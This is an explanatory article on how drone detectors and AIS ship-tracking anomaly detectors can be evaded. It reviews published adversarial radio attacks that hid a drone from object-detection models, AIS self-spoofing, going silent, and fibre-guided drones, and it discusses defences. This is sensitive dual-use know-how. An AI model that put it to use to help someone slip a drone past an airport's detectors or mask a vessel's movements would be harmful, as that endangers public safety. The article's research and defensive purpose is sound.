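# Adversarial evasion of drone detectors and ship-tracking anomaly detectors

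## What do these detectors measure, and what counts as evading them?

A drone detector is a set of sensors and software that warns of small unmanned aircraft near a place such as an airport or a power plant. A ship-tracking anomaly detector is software that searches vessels' position reports for patterns that suggest smuggling, sanctions evasion or interference with navigation. Both recognise an object by its signature, a measurable trace such as rotor noise, radio bursts or a ship's track.

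Developers mostly train and test these detectors on drones and ships whose operators are not trying to fool them, but some operators do try. Evasion means changing what a detector receives while it is in use, so that it misses or mislabels its target. Evasion is adversarial when the operator uses knowledge of how the detector works to choose the change. The scope for adversarial evasion depends on what the detector measures and how much control the operator has over that quantity.

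### Four ways to notice a drone

Radar transmits radio waves and measures the echo. It gives the distance to the target directly and works whether or not the drone transmits anything. Small targets are harder to detect. Shulman (2026) notes in *EchoHawk*, a study built around an open acoustic detector, that consumer drones return a weak echo and that clutter near the ground can hide them. Birds also return weak echoes, and *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) names them as a source of false alarms.

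Cameras record light or heat. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025) lists visible-light cameras, thermal cameras for night use, and short-wave infrared cameras that work day and night. A building or a line of trees blocks the view of all three.

A radio detector picks up the link between a drone and its pilot. According to *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a control link that hops between frequencies produces scattered narrow peaks, while the video the drone sends back fills a wide, flat band. The detector needs only these outward features. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a guide to the privacy side of drone defence, describes such systems as analysing how a signal travels, not the content of the communication. Radio detection has long range and can also point to the pilot, according to *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool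 for Analyzing Drone Signatures* (2025). There is little for it to detect when a drone flies a stored route and transmits almost nothing.

Acoustic detectors use microphones to pick up the sound of a drone's rotors. A rotor with N blades turning at Ω revolutions per minute pushes the air N × Ω / 60 times a second, a rate called the blade-passing frequency. Two blades at 6,000 revolutions per minute give 200 hertz. Because the push repeats regularly, the sound also contains multiples of that frequency (400, 600, 800 hertz and so on), called harmonics. Shulman models the signature as these tones plus the broadband hiss of turbulent air. The sound loses 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, and air absorbs high tones faster than low ones, so only the lowest few tones from a distant drone reach the microphone. Those tones sound roughly like a lorry or a generator, and wind and background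 noise make detection harder still.

These quantities differ in how easily a drone pilot can withhold them. A drone can fly without a radio link but not without spinning its rotors, which is a large part of the appeal of microphones. Yet *UAS Detection Technical Considerations*, from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, treats radar and radio as the usual primary detectors, which raise the alert, and cameras and microphones as the means of validating it. Deceiving the microphone can still do harm in this arrangement, because the person monitoring the system may dismiss a correct radar alert that the microphone fails to confirm.

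### From raw signal to alarm

Most acoustic and radio detectors turn the signal into a picture before they judge it. Shulman's system takes 16,000 sound samples a second and cuts them into one-second clips. Within each clip it measures the power at each frequency over many short slices of time:

S(m, k) = | Σₙ x(n + mH) · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/N) |²

Here x is the recorded signal, w is a window that fades each slice in and out, N is the length of a slice in samples, and H is the number of samples from the start of one slice to the start of the next. S(m, k) is the power in slice m at frequency k. Plotting these values with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis gives a spectrogram, in which a hovering drone appears as a stack of horizontal lines.

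A classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, then converts the spectrogram into a score. A score above a set value raises the alarm. Some systems use two classifiers in sequence. *Sound of Surveillance* (2024) uses one model to detect whether a one-second clip contains a drone. If it detects one, a second model sorts the sound into the European Union's drone classes C0 to C3, which depend on weight and capability. A drone that evades the first model therefore also avoids the second.

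Radio detection works in much the same way. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that convert radio samples to spectrograms and pass them to object-detection models, the kind of software used to find cars or people in photographs. The model draws a box around each burst of transmission and labels it with the drone it came from. Reusing image software saves a great deal of work, but the detectors also inherit its known weaknesses.

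### What a ship reports about itself

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their own identity, position, speed and course by radio to other ships, shore stations and satellites. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, decides which ships must carry it. The IMO's *AIS transponders* lists ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Crews must keep the equipment on at all times, except where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information. A ship's flag State, the country where it is registered, may exempt certain ships.

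Large ships carry Class A AIS equipment, which reports their position every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)* lists the contents of each report: an identity number (the Maritime Mobile Service Identity, or MMSI), navigational status, rate of turn, speed, latitude and longitude, course, heading and the second at which the position was fixed. Every 6 minutes a longer message adds the ship's name, call sign, IMO number, type, dimensions, draught, destination and expected time of arrival. Class B equipment, common on smaller craft, transmits at lower power, less often and without the voyage details.

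AIS reports a ship's coordinates in steps of a ten-thousandth of a minute of arc, about 19 centimetres of latitude, but that precision does not show that the position is true. The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver, and people on board type in the destination, arrival time and draught. *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, describes AIS as an open broadcast of unauthenticated, self-reported data. A receiver can decode a message, but the message has no signature to prove who sent it. Someone with suitable equipment can inject, alter or suppress messages. The main safeguard for accuracy is legal. U.S. regulations, for instance, require every AIS field to be entered accurately and kept up to date, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Automatic Identification System Encoding Guide* (2026) reminds vessel operators.

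A drone's rotor noise is a by-product of flight, whereas AIS messages are self-reported, so a ship can send false ones without changing its voyage.

A ship can trigger an anomaly detector without trying to deceive anyone. *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal to the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee from the 27 member states of the European Union and several shipping bodies, examined 2,115 arrivals in Rotterdam. Only 37% of the ships had entered the port's standard code as their destination. The other 63% used more than 30 different identifiers. A detector that treated every non-standard destination as suspicious would have flagged about 1,330 ships, nearly all of which had probably just entered their destination carelessly.

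### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

*Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between methods of learning to detect faults in ship machinery, and the same distinction applies to tracks and sounds. A model trained on labelled examples of both normal and abnormal behaviour can learn directly to tell them apart. The acoustic classifiers above do this with the labels "drone" and "no drone". An anomaly detector is a model trained only on examples of normal behaviour, so that it can learn what normal looks like and report departures from it.

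Drone developers can record as many drones as they have patience for. Confirmed cases of AIS falsification are harder to come by, so maritime systems lean towards anomaly detection. The model of normality need not involve machine learning. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, use a Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking, which predicts the next position of a ship on the assumption that it holds its speed and heading. The detector then measures the gap between prediction and report:

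e = distance(predicted position, reported position)

A gap above a set limit counts as a violation. This rule is reasonable because ships are heavy and change speed slowly, so a track that jumps across a bay is physically implausible, whatever the cause.

To evade a classifier, a drone's signal has to fall on the harmless side of a boundary that the model has learned, and that boundary may run through odd places where the training data were thin. To evade an anomaly detector, the observation only has to look ordinary. A detector of this sort does not test for smuggling, so a ship that carries illegal cargo along a usual route at a usual speed, and reports both correctly, shows no anomaly. A false report that stays within the normal range is also no easier to detect than a true one.

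### Thresholds and the two errors

A detector can fail to raise an alarm for a real target (a missed detection) or raise one for a harmless case (a false alarm). The alarm threshold, the score at which the system alerts its operator, sets the balance between these two errors. The figures below are from an invented example with 100 clips of drones and 1,000 clips of harmless sounds, each given a score between 0 and 1.

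| Alarm at a score of | Drones detected | Drones missed | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | 98 | 2 | 120 | 12% |
| 0.5 or more | 93 | 7 | 40 | 4% |
| 0.7 or more | 84 | 16 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.9 or more | 61 | 39 | 1 | 0.1% |

Every row uses the same model with a different threshold. Changing the threshold to reduce missed detections increases false alarms, and vice versa, so a detection rate means very little without a false-alarm rate.

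Shulman reports both detection and false-alarm rates from real recordings, with no recording session contributing clips to both training and testing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, his neural network detected 93.8% of drone clips and a simpler baseline method detected 72.3%. At 5% the figures were 96.8% and 87.5%, and at 10% they were 97.5% and 92.4%. The two methods would therefore look nearly equal if compared only at 10%.

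Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. A microphone system that scored each of the 3,600 one-second clips in an hour separately, and alerted on any positive, would raise about 36 false alarms an hour with no drone present. Designers therefore often require the evidence to persist before they count it as an event, as Raymaker and colleagues do with their ship tracks.

Evasion changes the target's score without changing the threshold. In the invented example, a drone that would normally score 0.8 could be altered to score 0.6, which would evade a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.5. The defender can respond by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but this produces four times as many false alarms. However, Raymaker and colleagues say that a tighter limit on their own distance check would cause more false alarms without improving sensitivity to the interference they were looking for,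 because honest position reports also contain errors.

### Adversarial examples

The change that lowers a score may be crude, such as a great deal of noise. It may also be slight and carefully chosen. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by a small amount, in order to change a model's output. If s(x) is the score that a detector gives to a signal x, the attacker looks for an alteration δ that solves

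minimise s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration and ε is the most that the attacker can afford or hopes to hide.

A small alteration can greatly change a detector's score if its effects on many input values add up. A spectrogram of 1,024 by 1,024 points contains about a million values. Suppose the score responds to each value in proportion and about equally strongly. Random changes push the score up in some places and down in others, so they largely cancel. Their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, which makes it about a thousand times the effect of a single change. If every change pushes the score down, the combined effect is about a million times that of a single change. The chosen alteration is therefore about a thousand times as effective as random noise of the same size. This ratio is only an illustration, because real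 models are more complex and real attackers cannot set a million values independently. But the effect is real. In the radio experiment by Gazit and colleagues, a designed signal defeated detection, while random noise of the same power hardly affected it.

Tests with noise and bad weather are useful, but they do not show how well a detector will work against an informed opponent. They sample possible disturbances at random, and the harmful ones may be so rare that random tests would never include them.

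### Why an altered file may be impossible in the air or at sea

In many studies of adversarial examples, the researcher changes some of the values in a stored file, such as a spectrogram, and gives the result to the model. An intruder has no access to the file and has to change the signal physically before it reaches the sensor.

This restriction is severe for radio. A spectrogram records power but discards phase (the position of a wave within its cycle), and its overlapping time slices share samples, so an edited spectrogram may not correspond to any possible signal. Darkening a point is harder than brightening one, because an added transmission reduces the received power only if it cancels the original wave almost exactly. Gazit and colleagues list the practical obstacles: transmitters have limited bandwidth and power, frequencies drift, reflections reach the receiver by several paths,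 and the added signal may arrive at the wrong moment. They therefore designed their alteration as a radio signal from the start.

Altering a drone's sound poses similar problems. An alteration computed for a clip at one distance will change when heard from another, because air absorbs more of the high frequencies over a longer path. Wind and a different microphone will also change it. The alteration must also leave the drone able to fly.

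A ship can easily send a single false position, because its transmitter can broadcast any coordinates that fit the message format. But the ship can change only what it sends, whereas a researcher who edits an AIS database changes every record of the voyage at once. Levy and colleagues put the range of an AIS signal at up to about 74 kilometres along the surface, so if a ship claims to be in another ocean, the receivers that pick up its message are still the ones near its true position. The false report also doesn't hide the ship from radar or satellite imaging.

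A successful attack on stored data shows that the model has a weakness, but only an experiment with real transmissions, real sound or real vessels can show whether an intruder can exploit it.

### Five terms for evasion

Evasion can result in suppression or disguise. In suppression, the detector does not register the target, as when a radio detector draws no box around a transmitting drone's signal. In disguise, the detector registers the target but labels it harmless. For example, a tanker that broadcasts the ship-type code of a fishing vessel still appears on the chart, but under a description that attracts less attention.

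Spoofing, jamming and silence can be means of evasion. Spoofing means sending false signals or data that a receiver accepts as real. When someone near a shipping lane transmits counterfeit GPS signals, a passing ship's navigation system computes a wrong position, which its AIS equipment then broadcasts. The crew is the victim in this case and may be in danger; Raymaker and colleagues cite the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea in May 2025. They use the term self-spoofing when a ship falsifies its own AIS messages while its navigation works correctly. The two can look similar in the data, even though the ship is responsible only for self-spoofing.

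Jamming overwhelms a receiver with interference so that it produces nothing usable. For example, a transmitter can flood the band in which an airport's radio detector operates. The detector then misses the drone, but it also misses everything else in the band, and a competent operator will notice. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver appears to keep working.

Silence means giving the detector nothing to receive. A drone that flies a stored route without a radio link is silent to a radio detector, and its operator needs no knowledge of machine learning to arrange this. The detector gives no warning because it records the same empty radio band when no drone is there. A ship can also go silent by switching off its AIS, but this may draw attention. Large ships are legally required to transmit, and shore stations should receive a report every few seconds while a ship is under way,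 so a gap in the record is a reason to investigate, even though poor reception is often the cause.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the detector. White-box means full access, gray-box means partial access, and black-box means none. Studies define these categories differently, which can change what a result means.

Gazit and colleagues defined four levels of attacker knowledge. The white-box attacker has the complete trained model. The gray-box attacker lacks it and trains a substitute with the same architecture (neural network design) on different recordings. The closed-set attacker designs one signal against substitutes of all five architectures in the study, including the target's. The black-box attacker uses only four of the architectures, and the attack has to work on the fifth. Success on a model the attack was not designed for is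 called transfer.

That last attacker is still fairly well informed. The substitute models were trained on recordings from the same collection as the target's, made with the same equipment and converted to spectrograms the same way. An outsider attacking a commercial product would have to guess at all of this, but one with money might buy the product and test against it at leisure, which the study's black-box attacker could not do. A buyer can't tell from the label "black-box" alone which of these attackers the test represented.

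With AIS, the gap between partial and full knowledge can be small. If a detector consists of a few physical checks with fixed limits, anyone who learns the checks and limits knows nearly everything about it, and published research has to describe both for others to repeat the work. The most demanding case is the adaptive attacker, who knows both the detector and the defence and designs the attack against both. A defence that stops earlier attacks may not stop this attacker.

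## Can a radio-based detector be made to miss a drone?

Gazit and colleagues made five radio detectors miss most of a drone's transmissions by broadcasting a second, weaker signal alongside them. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but they tested the attack in an office with the drone a few metres from the antenna. Whether the attack would work on a drone in flight depends on what these detectors look for and on how the second signal reaches them.

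### From radio samples to labelled boxes

A radio receiver measures the incoming wave millions of times a second. Each measurement, called an I/Q sample, is a pair of numbers that together give the wave's strength and phase. The detector turns these samples into a spectrogram, as an acoustic detector does with sound, and expresses the power in decibels.

In the experiment by Gazit and colleagues, each picture had 1,024 by 1,024 points and covered about 8.5 milliseconds of the 2.4 GHz band, which many consumer drones share with Wi-Fi. A burst of transmission appears as a bright rectangle. Its length represents the burst's duration and its height the bandwidth.

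An object-detection model then proposes many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score for every type of drone in its training data. It drops the boxes with low scores and keeps only the highest-scoring box when several cover the same burst. To hide a burst, an attacker has to lower the scores of all the boxes around it, because the model reports a detection if even one box remains.

Researchers score such a model by comparing its boxes with boxes around the true bursts. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and

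(area inside both boxes) / (area inside either box) ≥ 0.5

Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true bursts that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. A model that finds every burst and gives every correct box a higher confidence than any incorrect one has an average precision of 1.

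These methods do well when nobody is trying to fool them. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) cites spectrogram-based classifiers with accuracies above 95% and says frequency analysis makes them robust to noise and interference. In *From Lab to Field Trials* (2026), new radio models outperformed conventional ones outdoors, with weak drone signals and heavy interference from other transmitters, though none of that interference was designed to fool the models.

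### Earlier attacks on radio classifiers

The first adversarial attacks on radio models targeted modulation classifiers, which identify how a signal encodes its data. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, simulated such an attack using a public collection of 220,000 signals with 11 kinds of modulation. A designed perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power halved the classifier's accuracy, while random noise of the same power reduced it much less. The perturbation worked on any input and did not need to be synchronised with the transmitter. They conjectured that other learned models for radio signals would have the same weakness.

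A simulation can leave out the path between transmitter and receiver. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) warned that even a small loss on that path could leave the perturbation too weak to change the classifier's decision. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, therefore sent the attack between two radios 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart. Over that range the classifier's accuracy changed by less than 1%, with or without the attack, so the added distance did not weaken the attack. They also transmitted random noise of the same strength and a scrambled copy of the attack signal, but neither lowered accuracy much. However, a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which removed the frequency drift that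 separate devices would have.

Other researchers attacked radio fingerprinting, which recognises individual transmitters by tiny flaws in their electronics. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested a system that told apart ten low-power transmitters of a kind common in sensors. Their least informed attacker trained a different type of model on signals from different devices, yet still made the system misidentify 81.7% of transmissions. This attacker knew less about the target than the black-box attacker of Gazit and colleagues. But Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to stored signals directly before the classifier, so the result does not show whether the attack would work over the air.

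These attacks all made a model choose the wrong label. A drone's operator would often prefer that the model draw no bounding box. Gazit and colleagues describe their attack as the first physical attack on radio-based detectors that draw bounding boxes.

### Hiding one drone among several

The attacker in their experiment wants to hide one type of drone while the detector goes on finding the others, which rules out jamming the whole band. The attacker chooses their own drone's channel but has no control over any other drone. The interfering signal comes from a separate transmitter that isn't synchronised with the drone, so the same signal has to work whatever the drone is sending. The researchers also limited its strength to well below that of the drone's signal.

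They recorded four drone models: the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600. They then trained five detectors. Four were versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object-detection models, and the fifth was Faster R-CNN, an older design.

In the digital tests they added the interfering signal to recorded radio samples before computing the picture. These are the average precisions for the main target, the Mavic 2 Zoom:

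| Condition | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Random noise | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| White-box: the detector itself | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Gray-box: a substitute of the same architecture | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Closed-set: substitutes of all five architectures | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
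| Black-box: the other four architectures only | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The random noise is a control for the effect of added power, since any extra signal makes the picture less clear and might blur the edges of the drone's bursts. The noise added the same power and changed no score by more than 0.01, so added power alone probably did not cause the failures.

The random noise in this control spreads its power evenly over the band, but a designed signal can spread it unevenly. A stricter control would use noise with the same spread over frequency as the designed signal. Gazit and colleagues do not report one. The other rows of the table partly make up for this. All four attacks had the same power limit, yet average precision ranged from 0 to 0.64 depending on which models the attacker had designed the signal against. If the spread of power were the whole explanation, knowledge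 of the model would hardly matter.

The attack's effect depended heavily on how much the attacker knew about the detector. Average precision across the five detectors had a mean of 0.94 without interference and 0.03 in the white-box attack, where the attacker had the trained model. When the attacker had only a substitute with the same architecture, trained on other recordings, the mean was 0.49. When the substitute's architecture was also different, it was 0.52, which is still poor. For a manufacturer, this suggests that keeping the trained model secret offers some protection and that keeping its general design secret adds very little.

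The interference harmed detection of the other three drones less. Mean average precision for these drones was 0.96 to 0.99 without interference, 0.81 to 0.96 in the white-box attack and 0.94 to 0.98 in the black-box attack.

### Uneven results on the other drones

Gazit and colleagues also tried to hide each of the other three drones, this time only with closed-set attacks. They describe the results as typically similar. The average precisions are more mixed than that suggests:

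| Target drone | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrice 600 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Mavic Air | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Mavic Pro | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

In four of the fifteen cases, average precision stayed at 0.80 or higher. When the researchers tried to hide the Mavic Pro from YOLOv5, it kept an average precision of 0.90, while average precision for the other drones fell to 0.84, which made them harder to detect than the target.

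No detector resisted every attack. Faster R-CNN held up well for the Mavic Pro and Mavic Air but had the lowest closed-set score of the five detectors for the Mavic 2 Zoom. YOLOv11 scored below 0.4 for all four drones. A buyer can't assume that a robustness result for one type of drone holds for another.

### Through the air

For the physical test, Gazit and colleagues transmitted the closed-set signal for the Mavic 2 Zoom beside the real drone, with the other three drones also transmitting. They placed the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiving antenna and counted the share of transmissions that each detector missed at a fixed confidence threshold. Each range covers the five detectors:

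| Distance | Target missed, no attack | Target missed, attack | Other drones missed, no attack | Other drones missed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.3–14.7% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 1.7–9.4% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 1.1–12.3% | 3.3–18.3% |

In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, the detector missed at least 99% of the target's transmissions. The exceptions were YOLOv9 at 3 metres and Faster R-CNN at all three distances.

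The figures for the other drones are harder to interpret because the researchers could not repeat the exact timing of the signals. They recorded with and without the attack one after the other, and conditions may have changed in between. YOLOv11 at 5 metres missed 3.9% of the other drones' transmissions without the attack and 16.0% with it, which looks like a side effect. Faster R-CNN, however, missed fewer of them under attack at every distance, and interference is unlikely to have helped it. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but the rise in missed target transmissions is far too large to be explained by changed conditions.

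The attack appears to have worked better through the air than on recorded data, where the same closed-set attack left average precisions of 0.23 to 0.54. This may be partly because the two results use different measures. Suppose interference lowers the score of every true box from 0.9 to 0.2, while the false boxes score 0.1. Average precision is still 1, because the true boxes still rank above the false ones, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every burst. If something like this happened in the office, a lower threshold would recover some of the lost transmissions but cause more false alarms. Gazit and colleagues give no results at other thresholds, so the number of extra false alarms is unknown.

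A detector can also miss most bursts and still detect the drone, though this does not help the detectors that missed every burst. Faster R-CNN missed 87.5% of bursts at 7 metres, so it still detected one in eight. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one detection in 20 bursts would be 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. They probably are not independent, since the same interference affects every burst, and a system that waits for several detections before it alerts would do worse.

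### What the office test leaves open

Gazit and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and acknowledge the main limits. They tested in an office, at fixed distances, with drones that were switched on but idle. The target also stayed on one known channel. An operator protecting an airport needs to detect a flying drone hundreds of metres or several kilometres away, where several conditions differ from those in the office.

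The strength of the interference at the receiver is probably the most important factor. The researchers adjusted their transmitter until the received interference matched the digital tests, but an attacker outside the fence cannot measure what the defender's antenna receives. In open air, received power falls to a quarter when distance doubles, so as a drone moves away from the antenna, its signal weakens relative to interference from a transmitter on the ground. The ratio of signal to interference, which the researchers held constant in the laboratory, would therefore change throughout the flight.

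A transmitter on the drone itself would avoid this problem, because both signals would fade together. But it would add weight and draw power, and at long range the weaker interfering signal would fall below the receiver's background noise before the drone's own signal did. Sandler and colleagues simulated this effect on their modulation classifier by adding noise to the attack. With enough noise, the attacks designed to work on any input did no more harm than the noise alone. Only an attack computed separately for each input remained effective, and that takes too much computation to run live on a radio link. The signal that Gazit and colleagues used also had to work on any input from its target, so it may share the weakness, though nobody has measured this for drone detectors.

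The signal also changes as the drone flies. Reflections from buildings and the ground vary, the drone's antenna turns relative to the receiver, and the drone may change channel to avoid interference. Some of these changes could make the attack fail, and others could make the drone harder to detect even without an attack.

The fixed channel also makes the physical test's evidence of selectivity harder to interpret. The other three drones selected their own channels, so interference that happened to be strongest around the target's channel would have left them detectable because they were elsewhere in the band. The researchers report no random-noise control over the air. Such a control would have helped to test this explanation, and Sandler and colleagues had already shown how to run one.

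No other group appears to have published a replication as of late 2026. The office test showed that real transmissions can carry the attack and that real receivers do not filter it out, but it did not measure how often an intruder would succeed in the field. That rate could be much lower than 71.5 to 100%, though nobody has shown the detectors resisting the attack at any range.

### Defences for radio models

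Gazit and colleagues suggest two defences, adversarial training (training on attacked examples) and radio anomaly detection, but test neither.

Interference that has to work on all of a drone's transmissions keeps recurring, so an anomaly detector trained on a site's normal radio background could look for it. But the band is busy, and a new router or a crowd of phones also departs from normal. An operator who gets an alert for each of these will soon stop paying attention.

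An attacker can also try to make the interference look ordinary. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) describes perturbations shaped to follow the same statistical distribution as natural receiver noise. They completely fooled a neural network whose only task was to tell the two apart. The perturbations imitated a simple mathematical model of noise, which is easier to copy than the changing background of a real site, and the models under attack did not detect drones. Still, the result shows that an adversarial signal need not look strange. Methods for detecting altered images may not help either, because transmission through the air destroys some of the statistical traces they rely on, according to *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019).

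A simple energy detector, which registers a burst whenever the power on a given frequency rises, may be harder to fool. The interfering signal misleads the model about the drone's transmission but does not remove the transmission's energy from the band. Gazit and colleagues used an energy detector to label their training data, then checked its results by hand. However, they had a shielded room and knew which frequencies the drone was using. A defender has neither advantage, and an energy detector cannot tell a drone from a router. At a remote site with little radio traffic, though, an unexplained burst may be enough to justify a visual search for a drone.

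Many commercial systems also compare signals with a library of known drones. In *Why drone detection is becoming a spectrum intelligence problem*, Bill Ostrowski of MyDefence, a counter-drone vendor, told Military + Aerospace Electronics that a library can match only signals someone has already captured and analysed, and that AI covers the signals still missing from it. The division may not be that simple, because the learned models in the office experiment failed on a drone they had been trained to recognise. It is not known whether a library match would have worked under the same interference.

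The newest tested defence cleans the signal before classification. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recover clean signals from copies with artificial noise added. The idea is that an adversarial perturbation is also a kind of noise, so the network will remove it without having been trained on that attack. They tested the defence on a modulation classifier with 24 classes, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

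| Signals | Accuracy with the denoiser at its fixed setting |
|---|---|
| Clean | 70.0% |
| Standard iterative attack, weakest to strongest | 42.3% to 37.1% |
| Momentum version of that attack, weakest to strongest | 34.6% to 22.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that the denoiser improved accuracy under the standard attack by at least 20.58% relative to adversarial training, or about 7 percentage points at accuracies around 40%. It also needed only about a twelfth of the computing time. But the classifier was still wrong more often than right under either attack in the table. Cleaning also reduces accuracy on unattacked signals, because the network removes real detail along with the noise. Accuracy on those signals was 80.4% at the gentlest setting they tried and 37.7% at the harshest.

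The tests were digital and involved no drones. More seriously, Liu and colleagues describe no attack designed against the denoiser and the classifier together, which an adaptive attacker would attempt. Sandler and colleagues noted in 2022 that no defence for radio classifiers had a theoretical guarantee, and that defences against particular attacks often fail against later ones.

### Drones that transmit little or nothing

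An intruder may not need any of this, because a radio detector misses drones that transmit outside the bands it covers. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think-tank, describes an arms race over this in Hindustan Times' *Drones don't just blow up the enemy*. In the war in Ukraine, control links have moved to higher and lower frequencies to escape detection. They also hop between frequencies thousands of times a second, so a transmitter may be detectable only momentarily, and they increasingly blend into background noise or hide within Wi-Fi.

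Fast frequency hopping alone does not defeat the kind of detector described here. A radio that hops 2,000 times a second stays on each frequency for half a millisecond, long enough to fill about 60 of the 1,024 time columns in each picture. Hopping becomes a problem when the detector covers only part of the frequency range or the bursts are too weak to stand out.

A drone can evade a radio-based detector by flying without a radio link. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a proposal for a system with several kinds of sensor, calls this a weakness of all radio-based methods, because military drones can increasingly navigate on their own and transmit nothing. The operator of such a drone gives up live control and live video, which rules out some tasks.

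A drone can receive commands and send video as light through a thin fibre-optic cable that it unwinds from a spool as it flies. Jamming has no effect on this link, as dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains, but the spool limits the drone's range and how much else it can carry. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber-Connected Military Drones Are Rewriting Modern Warfare* (2026), most models carry 6 to 18 miles (about 10 to 29 kilometres) of cable, and the technology costs only a couple of hundred dollars. Armed forces first used fibre-optic drones in Ukraine, and Hezbollah has since adopted them in Lebanon.

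The use of fibre-guided drones is still growing. In November 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence-technology adviser to Ukraine's president, reported that Russian forces were using more fibre-guided Molniya drones in several parts of the front. He said they were hard to detect and impossible to stop with electronic warfare (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026). These are military cases, and the cable may snag in a city or around an airport, but the parts are cheap.

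The adversarial attack matters most for drones that depend on a live radio link, which include most consumer models. If a drone flies without one, the robustness of a radio detector is irrelevant.

A receiver that listens for a drone's own signals is unlikely to detect a fibre-guided drone, but other passive sensors, meaning sensors that transmit nothing themselves, may still do so. TecnoAndroid's *Archer Fiber, il drone FPV che comunica via fibra ottica* therefore goes too far in describing an American-Israeli model as virtually invisible to passive sensors. Cameras and microphones are passive, and a cable hides neither the airframe nor the rotor noise. Some radars are passive too. Udinmwen's *UK passive radar hunts drones without transmitting a single signal* (November 2026) describes a new system from the British defence company BAE Systems that detects drones using ordinary television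 and mobile-phone signals. The drone does not need to transmit anything, but the article gives no independent test results. Low-flying drones are hard for any radar to detect, and Broadband Breakfast says that fibre-guided drones fly low enough to be almost undetectable by radar.

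## How robust are detectors that listen for drones?

Microphones can detect a drone by its rotor noise even when it has no radio link, but it is not known whether the drone's operator could fool the detection software. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of adversarial evasion against an acoustic drone detector, whereas radio detectors have been tested this way in an office. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, lists adversarial robustness as an unsolved problem. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) names sound mimicry as a threat but does not test it.

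That leaves indirect evidence: the physics of rotors, tests in noise with no attacker present, and attacks on other systems that interpret sound.

### Why a rotor's pitch is hard to change

The blade-passing frequency rises and falls with the speed of the rotors, which the pilot cannot set freely. To hover, the rotors must together produce a thrust equal to the drone's weight, and for a given propeller the thrust rises roughly with the square of the rotor speed:

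T ≈ k · Ω²

Here T is the thrust, Ω is the rotor speed and k depends on the propeller and air density. If the rotors slow by 10%, a 200-hertz tone drops only to 180 hertz, but thrust falls to 0.9² = 0.81 of its former value and the drone sinks.

A listener can use the same relation to infer something about the load. If a 1-kilogram drone carrying a 200-gram package releases it, the drone can hover with its rotors at 91% of their former speed, and a 200-hertz tone drops to about 183 hertz. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) describes a system that infers deliveries from the estimated blade-passing frequency.

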